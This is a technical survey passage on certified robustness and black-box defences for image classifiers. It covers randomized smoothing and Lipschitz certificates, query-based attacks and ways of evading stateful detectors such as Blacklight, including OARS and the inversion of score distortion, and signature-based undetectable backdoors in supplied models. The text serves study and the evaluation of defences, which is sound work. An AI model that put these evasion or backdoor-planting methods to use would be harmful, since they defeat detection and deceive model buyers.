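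4. If $p$ is above 1/2, return the candidate and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Otherwise, abstain.

The copies in step 2 have to be fresh because the winner of a small vote often owes part of its lead to luck.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and $f$ returns the candidate on about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies. The lower bound is then 0.99, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.326, and the certified radius is about 1.16. A change within that radius could turn one colour value from 0 to 1, or shift each of 1,000 colour values by about 9 levels on the 0–255 scale.

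The number of samples limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the lower bound on the probability is $0.001^{1/100{,}000}$, or 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. A million samples raise this limit only to 4.3σ.

### Why the form of the base classifier does not matter

For a fixed change δ, the proof has to show that $f$ still returns the winning label, A, on more than half of the noisy copies of $x+\delta$. It assumes only that $f$ returns A on a share of at least $p$ of the noisy copies of $x$, so it works by finding the worst classifier that meets this assumption.

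Such a classifier can give some other label to noisy copies of $x$ with a total probability of $1-p$. It does the most damage if it spends this allowance on the points that become most likely when the centre moves from $x$ to $x+\delta$. At a point $z$, the density after the move divided by the density before it is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

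This ratio depends only on how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of δ. The worst classifier is therefore linear, with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. Moving the centre towards that boundary leaves label A with a probability of

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which is above 1/2 exactly when δ is shorter than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. In the example, the worst classifier still returns A on 91 percent of noisy copies after a change of 0.5, and on half of them after a change of 1.16. Any other classifier with the same vote at $x$ does at least as well.

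The proof uses no gradients, layers or training data. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the black-box property of smoothing. The base classifier could therefore be a random forest or a nearest-neighbour rule. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier's majority vote, so a single prediction by the base classifier remains as fragile as before.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without more information about $f$, because for any larger change to the input, the linear classifier in the proof produces the same votes but changes its label. Smoothing does not change the predictions of a linear base classifier with two labels, and the certified radius then equals the exact l2 distance to the boundary, apart from sampling error. For other classifiers, the true distance can be larger.

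### The price in accuracy and time

A large radius requires a base classifier that is reliable under heavy noise. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 27.7, about 24 times the certified radius in the example. Ordinary training doesn't include images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues added the same kind of noise to the training images.

Noise can also stop the smoothed classifier from ever predicting a narrow class. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when a single number lies between 0 and 0.2, and "no" otherwise. With σ = 0.5, even a perfect base classifier answers "yes" on only 16 percent of the noisy copies of 0.1, the midpoint, so the smoothed classifier never answers "yes".

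On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed network with σ = 0.25 had a clean accuracy of 67 percent and a certified accuracy of 49 percent at an l2 radius of 0.5. With σ = 0.5, clean accuracy was 57 percent and certified accuracy was 37 percent at a radius of 1. With σ = 1, clean accuracy was 44 percent and certified accuracy was 12 percent at a radius of 3.

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a single graphics card, and a CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds. At that speed, ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs would take 64 days, so the group certified 500 of them. A prediction without a radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the classifier abstained on 12 percent of photographs because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1 percent. An attacker can make the classifier abstain, without changing its majority label, by moving an input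 to a point where the vote is nearly even.

Hardware has improved since 2019, and certification can run even on very small machines. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 results from a Raspberry Pi 4 with up to 10,000 samples.

### The l-infinity norm in high dimensions

Converting an l2 radius to the l-infinity norm means dividing it by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. The l2 radius of 1.16 therefore guarantees an l-infinity radius of only about 5.3/255 on CIFAR-10. On a 224 × 224 colour photograph it guarantees only 0.8/255, less than one grey level. To certify 8/255 with the same 99 percent vote, σ would have to be 0.75 on CIFAR-10. On the photograph it would have to be 5.2, more than five times the range from black to white.

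Noise with a different distribution might seem likely to help, since uniform noise does well in the l1 norm. But three groups proved in 2020 that it helps little in the l-infinity norm. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered noise that is independent in every coordinate, with the same symmetric distribution and standard deviation σ. Their worst case is a base classifier that adds up all the coordinates. Shifting each coordinate by ε moves the sum by $\varepsilon d$, while the standard deviation of the noise in the sum is only $\sigma\sqrt d$. This is the same arithmetic that makes linear models vulnerable. It limits the certified l-infinity radius to

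$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2d}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_2}}\right),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two most common labels. At 99 and 1 percent, the limit is $7.1\sigma/\sqrt d$, and normal noise already achieves $2.3\sigma/\sqrt d$. Kumar and colleagues also found on CIFAR-10 that the shape of the noise had almost no effect on how often the base classifier was right, which depended on σ.

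Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allowed noise of any kind, including noise that is correlated between pixels. If some test could tell the noise from a shifted copy of itself, that test would make a base classifier whose smoothed version the shift could fool. The noise must therefore look nearly the same after every shift within the budget. Suppose a lead of γ between the two most common labels has to be enough to certify an l-infinity radius of ε for every base classifier. The average variance of the noise per coordinate is then at least

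$$\frac{\varepsilon^2 d}{800}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma^2}.$$

With ε = 8/255 and γ = 0.5, this requires a noise standard deviation of at least 0.09 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on a 224 × 224 photograph. The constant 800 is loose, so the noise may have to be much stronger. Blum and colleagues conclude that smoothing can do little better than certifying an l2 radius with Gaussian noise and dividing it by $\sqrt d$.

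*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) has the broadest of these results, which also covers noise that varies from one input to the next. It proves that a certificate based only on the label probabilities cannot reach useful accuracy at l-infinity radii beyond the order of $1/\sqrt d$.

None of these limits applies to certificates that use more than the votes, as Kumar and colleagues note. The votes can leave out a lot, as they do for the rule that separates black images from white ones by average brightness. The formula for linear models proves that an all-black CIFAR-10 image is at an l-infinity distance of 0.5 from this rule's boundary, but smoothing with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples certifies at most 8.8/255, or about 0.03. The robust tree ensembles described earlier had a certified accuracy of 78 percent on MNIST at an l-infinity radius of 0.2.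 To certify the same radius through the l2 norm, smoothing would need an l2 radius of 5.6, which at 100,000 samples requires noise with a standard deviation of at least 1.47.

Higher resolution need not shrink the certified l-infinity radius if the extra pixels only repeat the same content. A classifier can average neighbouring pixels, which cancels much of the noise, so σ can grow with $\sqrt d$ and offset the formula's division by $\sqrt d$. Kumar and colleagues tested this by shrinking CIFAR-10 images to 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 pixels. With weak noise, the larger versions had larger certified radii, even in norms where the formula divides by a power of $d$. But when they compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at the same σ, ImageNet's l2 radii were not substantially larger, so its l-infinity radii were smaller by nearly the factor of seven in the formula. Telling ImageNet's thousand classes apart takes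 finer detail than telling CIFAR-10's ten apart, and noise destroys that detail.

Other methods smooth in fewer dimensions. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) first removes directions in which the data hardly varies, so an attacker can't use them. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) smooths in a lower-dimensional space and certifies an l2 radius for the original image.

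### A denoiser in front of an unmodified classifier

Training a new base classifier for every noise level is inconvenient, and impossible for someone who can use a classifier but not retrain it. In 2020 Salman and colleagues became the first to use smoothing to certify classifiers that were already trained. Their method, denoised smoothing, puts a denoiser $D$ in front of the existing classifier $c$, so the base classifier becomes

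$$f(z)=c(D(z)).$$

The smoothing theorem holds for every function $f$, so it applies to a denoiser followed by a classifier $c$ without a new proof. A poor denoiser makes $c$ give inconsistent labels, which lowers $p$ and shrinks the radius, but the certificate remains valid.

In 2022 two groups, one led by Carlini and one by Xiao, used diffusion models as denoisers. These image generators learn to turn noise into pictures by removing a little of it at a time, so they are well suited to removing the noise that smoothing adds. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) compared several methods on ImageNet. Diffusion-based methods certified the most images, and the paper's own method came next and ran 9 to 12 times as fast.

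### Certificates that use the structure of a network

Exact verification of a neural network either finds an adversarial example within the budget or proves that none exists. It resembles the integer program for tree ensembles, with yes-or-no variables that record which neurons are active. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that it had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 neuron outputs, and that networks of that size needed a special kind of training that made them less expressive.

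Bound propagation is faster. It passes a range of possible values through the network, layer by layer, and certifies the input if no value in the final range changes the label. Suppose an attacker can move a coordinate $x$ between 0.4 and 0.6, and two neurons both output $x$. The next layer subtracts one output from the other and adds 0.1, so the result is always 0.1. A method that tracks only the range of each neuron doesn't use the fact that the two outputs are equal, so it gets a range from −0.1 to 0.3. If the sign decides the label, the method cannot certify the input, even though no attack exists. Training can make the ranges tighter, but with one such method it often set many of a network's weights to zero.

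Lipschitz networks limit how fast the output can change as the input changes. If a two-label network has a score $f(x)$ with Lipschitz constant at most $K$, no change to $x$ within a radius of less than $|f(x)|/K$ in the l2 norm can alter the sign of the score. With more labels, one applies the same rule to the difference between the winning label's score and each other label's score, then takes the smallest radius. Computing this radius takes one run of the network and no random samples.

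It is hard to find a small $K$ that is still valid. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid $K$, but it can be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, although the two together leave the input unchanged. Designers avoid this problem by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Each such layer has a constant of 1, and so does any sequence of them.

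In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this design to two billion parameters. They proved that an ordinary convolution filter on one channel, with the image wrapped around at its edges, preserves every distance only if it has a single nonzero weight of 1 or −1. Such a filter just shifts the image, so they replaced convolutions with shifts of some channels by one position and used orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. Removing the shifts lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0 to 62.2 percent.

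Lipschitz certificates apply only to networks whose layers have known bounds. A decision tree has no Lipschitz constant because its output jumps at its thresholds, so certifying it requires either smoothing the tree or using an exact search.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Besides LipNeXt, the table below includes HyCAS, a network that combines smoothing with random changes to its attention layers. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports that HyCAS had the highest certified accuracy in its comparisons. The table also includes the 2019 result as a reference point.

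| Images | Method | l2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, with synthetic training images | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, with synthetic training images | 0.42 | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | HyCAS | 0.75 | 44.3% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, trained for the larger radius | 1.0 | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Cohen and colleagues, smoothing | 1.0 | 37% |
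| ImageNet | HyCAS | 1.5 | 32.7% |

At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, a smoothed network from 2019 still certifies many more images than the largest Lipschitz network. But a Lipschitz certificate takes only one pass and holds with certainty. Hu and colleagues object that smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes per image, and that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1 percent is too high for security-critical uses.

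Some of the highest reported figures need checking. HyCAS also has a reported certified accuracy of 8.52 percent on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2 with σ = 0.25. The standard procedure would need about 10 quadrillion samples per image to certify that radius, which is 8σ, so the figure either relies on a further guarantee about the network or is wrong. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025), which uses stronger noise in some pixels than in others, claims 58 percent certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1. If a method chooses the noise separately for each image, the attacker's altered image may get different noise, and the theorem of Cohen and colleagues does not apply without an additional proof.

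These radii are all small when converted to the l-infinity norm. The LipNeXt radius of 0.14 on CIFAR-10 covers changes of less than one grey level in every colour value. At the usual l-infinity budget of 8/255, the certified network on the RobustBench list has a guaranteed accuracy less than half of what the best empirical defence keeps under attack.

### Rounding errors

The smoothing proof assumes exact arithmetic, so a certificate can be false on a computer that rounds. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and the input is an all-black CIFAR-10 image, with the value 0 in every coordinate. Adding noise to 0 gives the noise itself, which can be as fine as 0.000881. If every coordinate is 0.01 instead, a noisy value near zero comes from a sum such as 0.01 − 0.00912 = 0.00088, and every such result below 0.001 in size is a multiple of 0.00001.

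A contrived base classifier can use this difference. It returns label A if any coordinate has an absolute value below 0.001 and is not a multiple of 0.00001. With σ = 0.5, it returns A on about 98.8 percent of the noisy copies of the black image, which gives a certified radius of about 1.1. It never returns A on noisy copies of the second image, which is only 0.55 away. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers keep about seven digits, but they are also more finely spaced near zero. A trained network is unlikely to behave like this, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for every base classifier.

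One repair is to store each pixel as a multiple of a small fixed step and round the noise to a multiple of the same step before adding it. The sum is then exact and equals the result of adding unrounded noise and rounding afterwards. The base classifier can be any function, so it can include this final rounding, and the theorem again applies to all images stored this way. The program still has to draw the rounded noise with the right probabilities.

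Lipschitz certificates also depend on exact arithmetic. To save time, Hu and colleagues update their orthogonal matrices using only the first few terms of an infinite series, so the matrices drift slightly from orthogonality. If 64 successive matrices each stretched some vector by 0.1 percent, the network's Lipschitz constant could reach $1.001^{64}$, or 1.066, and the certified radii would be up to 6.6 percent too large. After each pass through the training data, they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. They introduced this step to keep training stable, but the certificates also depend on it.

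### Certificates and the impossibility theorems

The theorems that bound every classifier also apply to smoothed classifiers, so certificates do not contradict them. Suppose a class is spread evenly over the cube of all possible images, and a classifier gives that class's label to at most half of the cube. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues then implies that at most 0.03 percent of the class's images are safe from l2 changes of 1. With σ = 0.5, a certificate beyond that distance requires a vote of more than 97.7 percent. Smoothing could therefore correctly certify at most 0.03 percent of the class beyond that distance, whatever the base classifier.

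Real photographs do not meet that premise, and certified accuracies of 37 percent or more at a radius of 1 are direct evidence that many ImageNet photographs lie at least that far from some accurate classifier's boundary. The bound that Fawzi and colleagues computed for CIFAR-10 is a tenth of the average l2 norm of the images, or about 3.1 if pixel values average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. It therefore also allows the radii in the table, which are much smaller.

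The hardness results for learning also still apply. Cohen and colleagues describe smoothing as reducing robust classification to ordinary supervised learning, since it only requires a base classifier that is accurate on noisy inputs. But learning such a classifier can be hard, as in the random-code task of Degwekar and colleagues, where the difficulty comes entirely from the noise.

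## Defences that rely on black-box access

A company can keep a classifier on its own servers and give users only its answers. An attacker then has to find the model's adversarial examples without seeing its weights, but the examples still exist. People call this a black-box defence, and use the same name for a defence added to a finished model without access to its internals, such as a filter that cleans each image before classification.

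Whether a system has an added defence is independent of whether it relies on hiding the model from attackers. Randomised smoothing is an added defence, but its certificate holds even if the attacker knows every weight. A network on a private server may have no added defence and rely entirely on secrecy. Putting a filter in front of a public network hides very little, because an attacker can download the same network.

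Both approaches are open to every model family, although the tests described below all used neural networks.

### Finding a direction without a gradient

The 2016 attacks on Amazon's and Google's classifiers used queries to train a substitute model. Later attacks question the target directly and need no substitute. If the service returns scores, the attacker can add small random changes $\sigma u_1,\dots,\sigma u_n$ to the input $x$, record how each one affects the score $s$ of the correct label, and compute

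$$g=\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(s(x+\sigma u_i)-s(x)\big)\,u_i.$$

An attacker can estimate the gradient from the model's outputs, step against it, and repeat from the new point. Natural evolution strategies (NES) is a common attack of this kind.

A black-box attack can work with a rough estimate of the gradient. For a linear score on CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 weights of equal magnitude, testing every coordinate separately takes 3,073 queries and gives the gradient's exact direction. An estimate from 100 random changes to the image has the right sign for only about 57 percent of the weights, but a step along those signs moves the score 14 percent as far as the exact attack, compared with typically less than 2 percent for a step with random signs.

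If the service returns only labels, the attacker can start from an image of another class and use binary search between it and the original to find a point next to the decision boundary. Twenty halvings locate the boundary to within a millionth of the starting distance. Small random steps from that point land on either side about equally often, so the labels returned show which directions lead away from the original class. On the same linear model, 100 labels collected at the boundary give the right sign for about 56 percent of the weights, almost as many as 100 scores do. HopSkipJump works this way, while other label-only attacks, such as SurFree and the Boundary Attack, try random steps and keep those that bring the altered image closer to the original.

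Price and rate limits do little to stop query-based attacks. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) tested five of them on undefended networks. On CIFAR-10, the median number of queries needed ranged from 760 to 6,447, depending on the attack. On ImageNet, one attack usually had not succeeded after 100,000 queries, and the medians for the other four ranged from 3,066 to 69,509. In 2019, Google's image service charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries and allowed 1,800 a minute (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019, *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*). At those rates, 69,509 queries cost about $104 and take 39 minutes. To stop the attacks, a defender has to recognise the queries or make the answers less useful to the attacker.

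### Recognising runs of similar queries

All these attacks send many nearly identical images, which honest users rarely do. Chen and colleagues built the first detector that looks for this pattern. It is stateful, meaning it remembers earlier queries. A small network turns each image into 256 numbers, so that similar-looking images end up close together. If a new query's average distance to the 50 nearest earlier queries from the same account is below a threshold, the service closes the account and clears its history. The researchers set the threshold so the detector would flag 0.1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images if someone sent them all in random order.

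The detector caught ordinary attacks about once every 51 queries, which is nearly its fastest possible rate because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. All of the attacks still succeeded eventually, but the detector forced the attacker to open an average of 288 accounts for the Boundary Attack and 6,377 for a label-only version of NES.

Chen's group then tried to evade their own detector with query blinding, which alters each query to look different from the others but should preserve its label. For example, adding 0.05 to every colour value moves a CIFAR-10 image by 2.77 in the l2 norm but hardly affects what it shows. With their best blinding method, which used a network trained to make such alterations, NES succeeded on 76 percent of images but triggered an average of 97 detections. If the service kept each user's last 10,000 queries, an attacker could avoid detection by flushing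 this memory with unrelated images each time, but this would cost a total of about $1,500 per adversarial example, compared with about $20 for the best attack on an undefended model.

Blacklight assumes that accounts are nearly free. It compares each query with those from all users and rejects suspicious ones instead of closing accounts. To compare images quickly, it computes a fingerprint in three steps:

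1. Round every colour value to a multiple of 50 on the 0–255 scale, which hides tiny changes.
2. Slide a window of 20 values (50 for large images) along the image and apply a one-way hash function, with a secret ingredient, to the contents at every position.
3. Keep 50 of the resulting hashes. If more than 25 match those of an earlier query, reject the new one.

In Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, Blacklight flagged 68.8 percent of the Boundary Attack's queries and at least 96.4 percent of the queries from each of the other attacks. With Blacklight running, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries on any of four image datasets. The detector by Chen and colleagues flagged fewer than 2 percent of queries because it kept clearing its memory, and an attacker with many accounts succeeded against it 78 to 100 percent of the time. Li and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks on Blacklight,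 including one that paused after each rejection until the daily reset. The fastest version of that attack needed about three years.

The arithmetic of Blacklight's fingerprint suggests that an attacker can keep queries far enough apart to avoid matches without exceeding the perturbation budget, although the Blacklight paper argued the opposite. Suppose a new query differs from an earlier one by one grey level in every colour value, up or down at random. Each value then has about a 1 in 50 chance of rounding differently, so a window of 20 values has a $0.98^{20}$, or 67 percent, chance of staying the same. About 33 of the fingerprint's 50 hashes match, and Blacklight rejects the query. With a difference of three levels, only about 15 match and the query gets through. The budget in these tests was 0.05, or nearly 13 levels.

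### Learning from rejections

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) describes OARS, an attack that uses rejections to find how far apart queries must be to get past the defence. The attacker sends batches of noisy copies of an image and counts the rejections. If there are too many, the next batch has more noise, and otherwise it has less. After a few rounds, the attacker has found the smallest spacing that usually gets through. The attacker then runs an ordinary attack with that spacing and replaces each rejected query with a new random one. Chen and colleagues had considered an attacker who learns from account closures, and estimated that copying their similarity network this way would take thousands of accounts, but OARS needs only a workable spacing and not a copy of the network.

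The table shows the share of 100 images on which each attack succeeded. PIHA is a detector similar to Blacklight but uses a different kind of fingerprint, and IIoT-SDA protects a malware classifier. NES and HopSkipJump had to produce a particular wrong label, while SurFree could produce any wrong label.

| Data and detector | Attack | Unadapted | Query blinding | OARS | Average queries, OARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
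| CIFAR-10, Blacklight | NES (scores) | 0% | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| CIFAR-10, Blacklight | HopSkipJump (labels) | 0% | 0% | 82% | 1,615 |
| ImageNet, Blacklight | NES (scores) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| ImageNet, Blacklight | SurFree (labels) | 0% | 0% | 93% | 1,006 |
| ImageNet, Blacklight | HopSkipJump (labels) | 0% | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |
| ImageNet, PIHA | SurFree (labels) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1,892 |
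| Malware, IIoT-SDA | HopSkipJump (labels) | 0% | 1% | 100% | 985 |

The detectors made attacks more expensive, but not by much. On CIFAR-10, NES typically needs about 900 queries against an undefended model, so Blacklight added less than a dollar to the cost. The largest increase, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet, was about $18. Newer attacks defeated the original detector by Chen and colleagues without using OARS, because they needed so few queries. On average, SurFree needed three accounts and HopSkipJump needed 21.

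A stricter detector wrongly flags more honest users' images before it stops the attack. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, it wrongly flagged 0.9 percent of about a million ordinary images, up from 0.2 percent, and every attack they tried still succeeded more than 63 percent of the time. When they ran Blacklight and PIHA together, attacks still succeeded 63 to 95 percent of the time. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) proves upper bounds on the detection rate for a broad class of similarity measures, so the trade-off between detection and false alarms does not come only from poor settings.

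Newer detectors use more than similarity. A surveillance camera also sends long runs of similar images, but unlike an attacker, it does not choose each image according to the last answer. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, therefore add a second test, which looks for a pattern over time in the scores of similar queries. They report that their system detected every attack sequence and raised false alarms on at most 6 percent of legitimate ones, compared with 42 percent for an earlier detector. It also withstood OARS. But OARS adapts the spacing of queries, not the pattern in their scores, so an attack designed against both tests could do better. Attacks have also improved. In experiments reported in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), Blacklight detected none of the paper's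 new label-only attacks but 95 to 100 percent of those by competing methods.

### Distorting the scores

Another defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA, 2022), leaves the label unchanged but returns misleading scores. Attackers who use scores try to lower the margin, the gap between the top score and the runner-up, until it reaches zero and the label changes. AAA divides the range of margins into intervals and reverses the order within each one. With intervals of length 6, it reports a true margin of 5 as 1 and a true margin of 4 as 2, so an attacker who lowers the margin from 5 to 4 sees it rise from 1 to 2.

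An attacker who suspects that the reported scores are distorted can accept changes that appear to make things worse. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) tested such an attack, which switches between lowering and raising the reported margin whenever it gets stuck. The paper also proposed a defence in which the reported margin jumps between a rising and a falling line, so that neither direction is reliable for long. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the undefended network classified correctly. Each attack had 2,500 queries and an l-infinity budget of 0.05. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under four versions of the attack, three of them adapted to distorted scores.

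| Defence | No attack | Standard attack | Worst of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| AAA, linear | 100% | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| AAA, sine | 100% | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 100% | 72.3% | 60.9% |
| Random noise on the input | 95.8% | 53.3% | 53.1% |

The 60.9 percent figure is probably too optimistic, because an attacker who knows the settings can undo the distortion, and none of the four attacks does this. In the first interval, from 0 to 6, the defence reports a true margin $m$ as either $1.8+0.7m$ or $1.8-0.3m$. The first formula never gives a value below 1.8 and the second never gives one above it, so the attacker can tell from the reported value which formula was used. For example, a reported value of 0.3 must come from a true margin of 5, and 5.23 must come from 4.9. The same method works in every other interval.

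Fu and colleagues point out that distorting scores also does nothing against label-only attacks, because it leaves the decision boundary unchanged. The same weakness has appeared in language-model defences that alter a model's output to stop others from training a copy on it. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that researchers tested these defences only against narrow kinds of attacker, and cites evidence that adaptive attackers weaken them considerably.

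### Attacks that send a single query

An attacker who makes an adversarial example on a substitute model can send it to the target just once. A stateful detector then has no earlier queries to compare it with, and distorting the target's scores doesn't hinder the attack. Chen and colleagues therefore combined their detector with ensemble adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples made against several other models. On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 0.05, this reduced the success rate of one-step attacks transferred from another network from 73.8 to 14.4 percent. The model's error rate on unaltered images rose from 7.8 to 14.6 percent, so the attacks succeeded about as often as the model erred without them.

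That result depends on the substitute being an ordinarily trained network. In the 2025 experiments by Awad's group described earlier, adversarially trained networks were much more vulnerable to examples made on other adversarially trained networks. This kind of training also doesn't stop an attacker who can send many queries. The Boundary Attack still succeeded on 95 percent of images, though it triggered 391 detections.

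### Adding a defence to a finished model

Stateful detectors and distorted scores can also be added to a model without access to its weights. They rely on the model staying secret, so they fail if the attacker has a copy. For example, if a company puts the stateful detector Blacklight in front of a network whose weights are public, an attacker can run projected gradient descent on a downloaded copy and send the company only the finished image.

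The other common approach is to change the input before classification. The defence in the last row of the table adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to pixel values between 0 and 1. It is meant to stop attackers who send queries, because noise in the answers hides the small differences that such attacks measure. It withstood the three adapted attacks, but the network misclassified about 4 percent of the photographs it had previously classified correctly. None of the attacks repeated a query and averaged the answers, which would cancel part of the noise. An attacker with the weights can average the gradient instead, as described earlier.

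For a public model, denoised smoothing is the better choice if its accuracy and running time are acceptable, because its certificate does not depend on secrecy.

### What queries cannot establish

A buyer may want to test a supplied model for robustness by sending it many inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that no such test can be conclusive if secure digital signatures exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. Anyone can check a digital signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one.

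A dishonest supplier can take any classifier and add a rule that changes the label whenever part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest. In a photograph, the signature could occupy the lowest bit of several hundred colour values, so adding it would change each of those values by at most one, far less than the usual perturbation budget. The supplier can therefore make an adversarial example from almost any image, even if the original classifier was perfectly robust. A buyer who only sends queries would have to forge a signature to notice any difference from the original.

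The argument applies to every model family, but it assumes that the supplier planted a backdoor, so it doesn't show that honestly trained models contain such weaknesses. A buyer can still use queries to certify a smoothed version of the supplied model, even if that model has a backdoor, but then has to use the smoothed classifier instead of the original.

### Evidence for a black-box claim

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It is the guidance on attacks and mitigations that NIST, the US standards institute, finalised in 2025 for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems. The initial version was voluntary, and neither version certifies particular products.

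A black-box claim needs to specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The goal matters because an attacker who will accept any mistake may need no perturbation. If a classifier is 92 percent accurate, such an attacker needs to try only about 13 ordinary images on average to find a mistake. Knowledge includes whether the attacker sees scores or only labels, knows the defence's settings, and can obtain the base model or similar training data. Capability includes the number of queries, counted across all accounts. A test with 2,500 queries is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who can buy 100,000 for $150.

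Within those limits, the test has to include attacks designed for the defence. A stateful detector needs attacks that learn from rejections, and a defence that distorts scores needs attacks that try to reverse the distortion. The test should also include label-only attacks and examples transferred from both ordinary and adversarially trained models. The success rate of attacks on Blacklight rose from zero to 99 percent on the same dataset once the attacker adapted, so even a perfect result against unadapted attacks is poor evidence of robustness.

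How often a defence rejects honest users' queries has to be measured on realistic traffic. At a false-alarm rate of 0.2 percent, it rejects 2,000 of every million legitimate queries, and a rate measured on unrelated photographs may be far below the rate for customers who send video.
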